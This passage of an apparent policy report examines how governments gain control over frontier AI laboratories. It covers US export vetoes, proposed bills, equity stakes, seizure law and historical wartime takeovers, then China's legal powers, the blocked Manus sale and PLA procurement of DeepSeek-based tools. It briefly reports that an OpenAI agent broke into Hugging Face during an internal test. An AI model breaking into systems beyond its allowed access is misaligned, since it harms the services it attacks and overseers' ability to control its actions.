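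On 4 October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to recommend how to oversee the technology. Its 120-day term ends on 1 February 2027, though the White House could extend its work or hand it to an agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is a vice chair, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is a member. Officials expect the Force to leave most risk management to the industry, according to the same report, although the presence of Michael and Hegseth might suggest a harder line.

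Clayton's first priority is a system for reporting incidents. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the Force is considering making reporting compulsory. He cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Compulsory reporting would give officials information they now have to ask for. They could use it to justify a veto over releases, though the reporting requirement would not itself give them one.

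### How much control a veto gives

The June order let the government decide who could use a system and when its developer could release it, which are two of the decision rights described at the start. It did not give officials the weights or any say in what Anthropic built next. A priority order under the Defense Production Act might have got them a working model, but it could not have kept that model from anyone else.

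Yet the veto produced more than the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. After 18 days Commerce had a new safeguard, early access to future models and a share of Anthropic's computing power for testing, while the Pentagon still had no unrestricted Claude after nine months. Some of this would have come anyway, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But a company that depends on selling its newest model will concede a lot to get it back on sale, especially if it is preparing to list its shares, as Anthropic was.

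Repeated use of these powers could let the government shape development without ever issuing an instruction. If officials objected to hacking skills in one model after another, a company might train fewer of them into the next. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the country has no standard way to assess a model's risks and respond in proportion, so it resorts to emergency powers. Companies can prepare for a known test much more easily than for a letter based on unpublished criteria, so they may avoid anything that might provoke such a letter.

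A veto also has limits, because a laboratory can keep using a blocked model internally, perhaps with only its American staff. The gap between the laboratory's models and those available to the public would then grow. If the laboratory can use the model to speed up its own research, a ban on release might even strengthen its position over competitors without such a model. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could also shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave the government its own reason to settle quickly.

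The damage extends to allies. The European Union spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos and lost it days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Governments that depend on American models learned that Washington could cut them off without consulting them.

### Courts and Congress

Courts could limit the power in principle but would struggle to act in time. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation in March, it won an injunction after 17 days. At the same speed, an injunction for Legion would have come on 10 July, ten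 days after the controls ended.

Congress also made such cases harder to bring. The 2018 export-control law exempts Commerce's decisions from the general statute under which people usually challenge federal agencies. A company must therefore show that officials went beyond the law or violated the Constitution, not merely that a decision was badly reasoned. Criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison discourage companies from ignoring an order and arguing about it later. Challengers still have a promising argument that remote access is not an export, because it concerns the limits of the law Commerce relied on.

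Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress objected on 18 June, asking Lutnick what evidence he had and what would end the restriction. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary.

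Many in Congress want the government to have more power over releases, with rules attached. A Senate draft reported in September would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and companies would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead, so officials could not block a model by doing nothing. Lutnick's letter set no such deadline. The bill would still leave an intelligence agency to judge whether a model is dangerous, and that agency might want the dangerous abilities for itself.

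The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow or shut down large AI systems after serious incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside testing. The Hugging Face break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

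Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If every Democrat supported a bill, four Republican senators would be enough to get it past a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks an override would be hard at present levels of concern and suggests attaching AI rules to must-pass bills (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, so members who want it to publish criteria for the next "is informed" letter could make that a condition of the funding.

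## Taking ownership of a laboratory

After the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, Anthropic still owned the model, held its weights and chose what to train next. A government that also wanted those rights would have to take over part or all of the company, or build a rival to it. The table lists ways to do this, from weakest to strongest. Its prices assume a company worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation OpenAI was seeking in autumn 2026 according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

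| Instrument | Decision rights that move to the state | What the state still lacks | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minority stake of 5% | A twentieth of the shareholders' votes | Any say over release, use, custody or research | $70 billion, or nothing if the company gives the shares away |
| Golden share or board seat | A veto over listed decisions, or one vote among the directors | The power to make the company do something | Usually a favour the company wants |
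| Purchase of control | The choice of directors, and through them most decisions | A hold on staff who want to leave | More than $700 billion |
| Seizure with compensation | All of them, with custody of the weights | A hold on staff who want to leave | About $1.4 trillion |
| State-run project | Everything about what the project builds | Private laboratories' models and staff, unless it absorbs them | Whatever Congress votes |

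### Five per cent of OpenAI

The shares the American government already holds in companies give it little say over them. In August 2025 it took nearly 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had promised but not yet paid. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) gives the figure as $11.1 billion, which includes grants Intel had already received. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. According to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, the government can buy another 5% if Intel loses majority control of its chip factories.

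The Pentagon has more influence over MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company in which it invested $400 million for an effective 15% stake. Much of that influence comes from being a customer, since the Pentagon also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years.

The idea of a public stake in AI companies came from OpenAI. Sam Altman raised it with Trump in 2025, and in April 2026 the company published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a share of AI's profits. In July the Financial Times reported early talks about giving the government 5% of OpenAI, with other American AI companies contributing similar stakes. The shares would go into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, valued the 5% at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation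 of $852 billion. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, it would be worth $70 billion.

Nobody has settled how the government would take the shares. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found no legal mechanism in June, and the Financial Times' sources thought a deal might need an act of Congress. Officials could not copy the Intel deal, because the laboratories have no comparable federal grants to convert into shares. They also disagreed about what to do with the money. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to fund investment accounts for American children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

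In an interview with TIME (2026) on 28 September, Trump said of taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). In the same interview he flatly rejected nationalising the frontier laboratories, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. He seems to see the shares mainly as an investment, since he boasted that the Intel stake had already earned $60 billion.

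Critics object that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Treasury would lose $7 billion on paper, while an order against a rival might raise the value of its stake. Equal stakes in every leading laboratory would reduce the temptation to favour one of them, but officials would still have a reason to protect those companies from newcomers and free open-weight models. However, a $7 billion loss is small beside a federal budget of about $7 trillion, so it would probably not deter a government that was seriously afraid of a model.

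A company might also claim later that officials had pressured it into handing over its shares. In 2008 the Federal Reserve demanded almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for an emergency loan. A federal judge ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no legal power to demand the shares, but he awarded the shareholders nothing, and an appeals court threw out the case in 2017 because the shareholders had no right to bring it. A laboratory that gave up shares while waiting for officials to approve its next model could make a similar argument, but its chance of success would also be uncertain.

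### Vetoes and board seats

A golden share gives its holder special rights regardless of how much of the company they own. The United States obtained one in 2025 as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. It gives the president a veto over closing certain plants, moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. When U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois that September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly threatened to use the veto, and the company reversed its decision.

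Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* lists golden shares for AI companies among current proposals. These would give governments vetoes to use when public safety is threatened. A golden share in a laboratory might let officials block the release of a model, the transfer of weights abroad or a sale to a foreign buyer. That would resemble the Commerce Department's June order, except that the company would have agreed in advance which decisions the veto covered. But officials could veto only what the company proposed, so they could stop OpenAI from releasing a model with strong hacking skills but could not make it build a tool to defend the power grid.

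A board seat gives its holder a vote and access to the company's internal papers, which is often more useful. But an ordinary director must act in the company's interest, so an official on the board could not simply follow orders from Washington. A large shareholding also does not always bring board seats at a laboratory. Anthropic set up a trust that can elect most of its directors and whose members have no financial interest in the company. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI's directors. A government that bought shares in either company would have to change those arrangements before it could choose who ran the company.

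### Senator Sanders's levy

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the government to have both a financial stake and voting power in the largest AI companies. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, that would give the public half of each company. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50%. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so its existing owners would keep their shares but own half the company instead of all of it. If it later issued ten shares to its staff, it would have to issue ten more to the Treasury.

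The levy would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations. A company with other businesses would first have to separate its AI work. This would be extremely difficult for Google, which uses the same models and data centres for search, advertising and its cloud.

Seven commissioners would vote the Treasury's shares. The president would appoint them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. No more than four could belong to one party. They would elect as many directors to each board as the shares allowed. Those directors could pursue worker welfare, public safety and other goals in the bill even when this harmed the company's finances.

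With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any resolution that needed a majority, but could not pass one that every other shareholder opposed. Many small investors don't vote, so the commission would usually win. The bill also gives the Treasury half of each class of shares, which would stop founders from keeping control through shares with extra votes.

Sanders said the public "must have the ability to slow it down." But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct. If it voted to delay training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies could argue that it was breaking this rule. The commission could try to slow one laboratory at a time, but that would help the others.

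The payments would also be hard to make. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund a year would give everyone more than $1,000. That is $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. Under the bill, payments must not require selling the shares, so the cash would have to come largely from dividends, but OpenAI and Anthropic still make losses.

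Opponents would probably challenge the levy in court as a disguised seizure. Judges normally distinguish taxes from takings, but the Supreme Court has left room to strike down a tax so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation. Opponents could also argue that the levy is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

TAG24 gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. The Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections improve its prospects a little. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) partly attributes those gains to anger about data centres. But Trump could veto the bill, and many Democrats might prefer an ordinary tax.

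### The price of a whole company

Buying a laboratory outright would be one of the largest purchases any government has made. OpenAI would cost $1.4 trillion, more than the roughly $1 trillion the United States budgeted for defence in fiscal 2026. A bare majority of its shares would cost $700 billion, or $910 billion with the premium of around 30% that buyers of whole companies commonly pay.

Anthropic's shares now trade, so its price is public. On 19 November, their first day on the market, they opened at $111.50, valuing the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Other reports gave different valuations at the same closing price. Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut* used a "fully diluted" count, which includes options and other claims that may turn into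 shares, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, probably counted only the shares already issued. A government buying the whole company would have to settle the options too, so the higher figure is closer to what it would pay. It would also take on Anthropic's promises to spend nearly $900 billion on computing.

When governments have bought large companies, the companies have usually been failing. In 2009 the US Treasury put about $50 billion into the bankrupt carmaker General Motors and received 61% of the new company. The Treasury chose to leave daily management alone, sold its last shares in 2013 and lost more than $10 billion. A laboratory in similar trouble would cost far less to buy than Anthropic would now.

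### What the courts would allow

Seizing a company would not save the government much money. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires it to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, which normally means the market price on the day of the taking. Courts base compensation on the owner's loss, so the Treasury would not have to pay extra for a model's military value. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that the government can't benefit from a fall in price caused by its own threat to take the property. If the Commerce Department had banned a model for safety reasons before the taking, lawyers could argue for years over how much of the fall in the company's price to ignore. The choice of day could matter a great deal, since Anthropic lost about $260 billion in value between its opening trades and the close.

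The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but does not give a president the power to take it. That power has to come from Congress or from the president's own constitutional powers. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The mills' managers kept running them under government orders. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman.

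Congress had passed laws on requisitioning property, but the government admitted that Truman had not followed them, saying they were too slow. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize factories in labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the case became the usual test of presidential power. He thought a president's power was strongest when acting with Congress's permission and weakest when acting against its wishes, with an uncertain zone in between. The mills went back to their owners, and the strike that followed lasted more than seven weeks.

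A president who seized an AI laboratory today would have less statutory support than Truman had, because the Defense Production Act's requisition power has since lapsed. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the president to take over a plant that refuses a priority order for supplies Congress has authorised for the armed forces, but the president must pay fair compensation. The law refers to plants, mines, articles and materials. Government lawyers might argue that a data centre is a plant and a model an article, but given *Youngstown*, a judge would probably want clearer authorisation from Congress. In an actual war, Congress could pass a law granting it within days.

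Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, the government can use any patented invention or copyrighted work without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" but can't get a court order to stop the use. The same rule covers contractors who use the invention for the government with its consent. An agency that already had a copy of a laboratory's training program could therefore run it, or hire another company to run it, and pay the owner later.

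Section 1498 does not require anyone to hand over a copy, and it does not mention trade secrets, which laboratories rely on to protect their weights and best methods. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. So if the government seized a secret training method and gave it to a rival laboratory, the method could lose nearly all its value, and the government would probably owe compensation for that loss.

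### Staff can resign

Even a legal seizure of a laboratory would not force its researchers to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, and California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers could leave immediately and work elsewhere. Congress could bring back conscription, but current law registers only men aged 18 to 25, and reluctant conscripts might not do good research.

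Compensation would make it easier for staff to leave. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake The Korea Times valued at nearly $150 billion at the offering price. If the government seized Anthropic, it would have to pay them roughly that much, which is enough to fund a new laboratory. Many other employees would become rich too. The government could offer them high pay, interesting work and an appeal to patriotism, and some would surely stay. It could also pay those who stayed partly in instalments, but it could not make the compensation the Constitution requires depend on their continuing to work.

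### What happened to earlier takeovers

The American government has taken over several private industries in wartime, and it gave most of them back.

| What it took | When | Who ran it | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railways | December 1917 to March 1920 | A federal Railroad Administration, with the companies' staff | Returned, after losses of more than $1 billion |
| Telephones and telegraphs | August 1918 to July 1919 | The Post Office, with the companies' managers | Returned, with higher charges |
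| Radio stations | April 1917 to early 1920 | The Navy | Returned, after Congress declined to make the Navy's control permanent |
| Factories and mines, often during strikes | 1941 to 1946 | The Army, Navy and other departments, usually with existing managers | Returned, often within months |
| Nuclear materials | From 1942 | The Army, then a civilian commission, through contractors | Private companies could own reactor fuel from 1964 |

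President Wilson took over the railways under a 1916 law because congestion was holding up war supplies. Congress then guaranteed the owners their average operating income from the previous three years. Officials ran the lines as one system and cut duplicate services, but they also raised wages faster than fares and freight rates. The telephone companies did better under government control. The postmaster general, Albert Burleson, believed in public ownership, but he left the companies' managers in charge and approved the higher charges they wanted. In both cases the government had the power to make decisions but relied on the companies' own staff to do the work.

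The wartime factory seizures mostly enforced labour settlements. Soldiers took over an aircraft plant in California in June 1941 to end a strike, and the government returned it to the company in under a month. In April 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his Chicago office after he refused to follow a government labour ruling. A judge later held that the seizure law covered producers, not shops, but an appeals court reversed the decision. Compensation could be very small. The government ran the Pewee coal company in 1943, and the company later won $2,241.46, the cost of a wage increase that officials had ordered.

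Radio is probably the closest parallel to AI because the state wanted a new technology as well as the use of equipment. During the First World War the Navy ran or closed the private stations and bought important patents. Rival firms held the patents needed for a good radio set, so the Navy promised to protect its suppliers from infringement claims, which let them combine the best designs. In 1918 Franklin Roosevelt, then a senior Navy official, warned Congress that such claims were hampering production. Congress responded by extending what is now section 1498 to contractors.

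After the war, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress for a permanent naval monopoly on radio, and Congress declined. In 1919 General Electric was about to sell powerful transmitters to the British-controlled Marconi company. Naval officers persuaded it not to, and General Electric founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American business. RCA's rules limited foreign ownership to 20% and allowed a government representative to attend board meetings, a role filled by Rear Admiral William Bullard. The Navy gave up the stations but got a strong American company free of foreign control. RCA also became a private near-monopoly, and the Justice Department sued it and its partners over this in 1930.

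### The Manhattan Project and a national AI project

No private company was making atomic bombs or plutonium when the Manhattan Project began, so the government had no existing industry to take over. The Army ran the project from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, who could claim scarce materials ahead of almost anyone else. The government paid about $2 billion and owned the plants, but contractors ran them. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. This arrangement gave the Army the right to make nearly all the decisions, while engineers kept their usual employers.

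The state kept control after the war, although many of the scientists went back to their universities. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear reaction, and of nearly all the plants that made it. Congress let private companies build reactors under licence from 1954 and own the fuel from 1964. This monopoly lasted far longer than the wartime takeovers, partly because few private owners had a business to recover and partly because an enemy could use the material directly in weapons. A government would find it harder to impose a monopoly on AI models, because companies already sell them to millions of customers and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them.

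Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted a project of this kind by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would not leave superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to a start-up, and compared doing so to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected the laboratories to merge their work more or less voluntarily rather than be literally seized, and to work with the government much as defence contractors work for the Pentagon. A few hundred leading researchers would then move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for enormous data centres. Trump's flat refusal to nationalise laboratories counts against the forecast, but the forecast period has a year or two left, and presidents have changed their minds quickly in wartime.

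Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how much computing power such a project could obtain if it were funded like the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme, on which the government spent about 0.4% and 0.8% of American GDP in their peak years. The higher share would now be about $244 billion a year. Epoch calculated that with this money and help in getting electricity, a project could buy the equivalent of about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips. By the end of 2027 it could do a single training run of roughly $2\times10^{29}$ operations, which is about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used and perhaps two years ahead of the trend at the time.

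Private spending has since caught up with much of this. Anthropic's computing commitments alone equal almost four years of Epoch's assumed budget. A national project's main advantage now would be that it could use the chips of several rival companies in one training run. Factories can't make millions of extra chips quickly, so the project would have to take many of them from the companies, and the companies' customers would notice.

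### Is ownership worth the trouble?

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that the US government would not need to own the laboratories. They predicted "soft nationalisation", a gradual tightening of government control like the one the Cairo Review later described, with a full takeover only as a last resort. They thought total nationalisation unlikely because American politicians favour private competition, because companies such as Google and Microsoft have built AI into the rest of their business, and because of the cost of buying Nvidia, then worth about $3 trillion and now about $3.6 trillion.

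One critic replied that it was a mistake to treat AI as an ordinary technology, because a government that was really afraid of superintelligence would find a way round the legal and financial problems, or would impose so many controls that they looked like a takeover. Defenders of soft nationalisation answered that politicians would be unlikely to go from ordinary regulation to a takeover in a few months. They expected officials to try weaker measures over several years first, and to go further if those failed.

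The events of 2026 fit that sequence fairly well, since the government has gained a say over releases without buying shares in a laboratory. The companies are now asking it to go further. On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress give the government power to block training or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. A government with those powers could influence what a laboratory builds next, at almost no cost to the Treasury. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that small developers, unlike big laboratories, can't absorb the costs of such rules. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

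Ownership would still give a government the profits, custody of the weights and the power to start work that the company would not choose to do. Some writers favour it. Spencer Ackerman called for nationalisation in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation and a "soft" kind, by which he means equity stakes and profit-sharing, not the regulatory controls that Cheng and Katzke had in mind. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that a government that part-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms and designs deserved support. He would use broad taxes and general regulation instead.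 The radio and telephone cases partly support him, because officials ended up protecting the established companies. His argument is weaker where there is little competition to lose, and only a handful of companies can now afford to train a frontier model. He also says little about dangers that competition might cause, such as a hurried release.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed turning OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if investors abandoned them. Institutions like the existing national laboratories would take over the research, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres as public utilities. Schneier and Sanders expected the companies to struggle because models lose their value within months and free alternatives are only slightly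 behind.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has collapsed so far. Anthropic's listing was a success, although OpenAI has postponed its own until 2027. If one of them did collapse, the government could probably buy its weights and code cheaply in bankruptcy without taking on most of its computing commitments. Schneier and Sanders would then have the government bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who wanted more go elsewhere. The people who left would probably include those who knew how to train the next model.

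## How China and states without frontier laboratories gain control

American officials would need a new law or a lot of money to take over a laboratory. Chinese officials already have many ways to influence private laboratories without owning them, and The Cairo Review argues that this gives Beijing less reason to seize one. Most other governments have no frontier laboratory to seize or influence, so they have to help build one, host somebody else's computers, or use somebody else's models.

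### Beijing's powers over private companies

Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Intelligence agencies may also demand this help directly, according to China Justice Observer's summary of the law. Murray Scot Tanner, writing in Lawfare soon after the law passed, saw signs that its drafters wanted companies to help gather intelligence, not just guard against foreign spies.

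Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law could be read broadly, to let an agency order a laboratory to hand over its weights or its users' questions. It could also be read narrowly, with the phrase "in accordance with the law" limiting agencies to powers they have under other statutes. A company that preferred the narrow reading would have no independent court to hear its argument. American law also compels companies to help with surveillance of foreigners abroad, but a court approves the rules each year, and Yahoo once challenged such an order in court. There appears to be no public case of a Chinese agency using Article 7 to obtain an AI model. The article concerns intelligence work, so it gives officials no obvious power to decide what a laboratory trains next.

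The Communist Party has branches inside private companies. Party rules call for one wherever there are three or more party members, and company law obliges firms to support the branch's activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. Committees in private firms usually have no such right, so their influence depends on who belongs to them and how much the founders want to please officials, which outsiders can rarely see.

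Small state shareholdings with special rights are easier to trace. In 2021 a company linked to the internet regulator took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. A similar body took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. These shares are a little like the US government's golden share in U.S. Steel, but the known cases mostly concern news and video businesses, where the state wants influence over content. ByteDance has said its arrangement relates to a news licence. City governments' investment funds have also bought shares in Z.AI, which gives them a financial interest but not necessarily special rights.

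Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This gave the Chinese government a routine veto over public releases almost three years before the US government improvised one for Fable 5. A technical standard from 2024 calls for developers to assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and to show that it refuses at least 95% of them. The Chinese rules concentrate on political and illegal content, and they exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory can use an unregistered model for its own research.

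Officials can also influence who gets computing power. The Cairo Review describes state-owned companies building large computing platforms. It also describes a new five-year plan that provides for government purchases and leasing of compute and a national system to monitor and dispatch it. If chips are scarce, a laboratory has good reason to work on projects approved of by the people who allocate them. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that Beijing has also issued guidance intended to limit laboratories' use of foreign chips. The new American limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad may give Beijing more influence over the laboratories by leaving them fewer other sources of compute.

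### The sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. When it launched in 2025 it ran on models from Anthropic and Alibaba, so the company's value lay mostly in its staff and the software it had built around those models. Its Chinese founders moved the headquarters to Singapore and cut the workforce in China. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company for more than $2 billion.

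China's Commerce Ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March the authorities stopped two of the founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, which cites the Financial Times. The sale had closed by then.

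On 27 April, the security review office of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The state-run China Daily carried the same announcement in *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus project* (Cheng, 2026). Neither report mentions Meta, a reason for the decision or the travel restrictions, so those details rest on other press accounts. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order refers to a project rather than a legal entity, as if to stress that moving the company's registration made no difference.

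The legal basis is clearer than the reasons. Rules in force since 2021 let the review office examine any foreign investment that brings "actual control" of a Chinese business in key technologies. *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), by Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, explains that control includes the ability to materially influence a company's staffing, finances or technology, and that the office may order the parties to undo a prohibited deal. Zhou infers that officials were worried about losing technology, data and skilled people to an American rival, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape regulation. TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) reports that two affiliated companies in Beijing were still active, and that Chinese rules restrict the export of core AI algorithms.

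Meta unwound the Manus deal, although a person briefed on China's decision had told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning, because "it's hard to unwind a done deal". By 12 June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee (2026), *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On 11 August, 106 days after the order, Manus said it was becoming independent again "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (quoted in ChinaTechNews (2026), *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*). China Daily confirmed this the next day and called it a rare unwinding (Zhang (2026), *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*).

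Beijing decided who could own Manus without, as far as is publicly known, taking shares or running the company. It could not take back whatever Meta's engineers had learned in the months they spent building the technology into Meta's products. The travel restrictions may have mattered as much as the order, because the founders' presence in China gave officials leverage over a company registered elsewhere. Washington would not have that leverage over the staff of a laboratory it seized.

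The Chinese authorities seem to want to apply this control more widely. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a report that American investment in Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance now needs government approval. Regulators are also tightening the rules on offshore companies that Chinese firms use to list their shares, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*. Duncan Clark, a consultant and early adviser to Alibaba, said founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Some founders may start their companies elsewhere as a result.

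### What the army's notices show

China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is to draw civilian firms and universities into defence work. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its purchasing notices online, and McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and together these companies won 764 contracts. But 11 of the 15 most frequent winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

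The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That total is tiny compared with China's military budget, but it excludes classified purchases, which the PLA does not publish. The researchers also defined AI broadly, to include robots, autonomous vehicles and virtual reality, so the figures do not measure how many language models are in use. A company that reports no state ownership may still have some.

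Requests for new systems give more detail about particular models. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-technology company iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" functions.

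A PLA research laboratory asked in May 2025 for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and a smaller Qwen model from Alibaba. The first is probably a version that DeepSeek made by distilling its R1 model into Meta's Llama. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 70 gigabytes and fit on one of the 16 chips. Since the weights are public, the PLA could run the model without DeepSeek's help or knowledge.

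The Chinese state buys DeepSeek-based tools mostly from companies other than DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement notices for such tools over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private firms won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds computers on Huawei chips. Reuters, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not verify all of these notices but separately found a dozen that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen.

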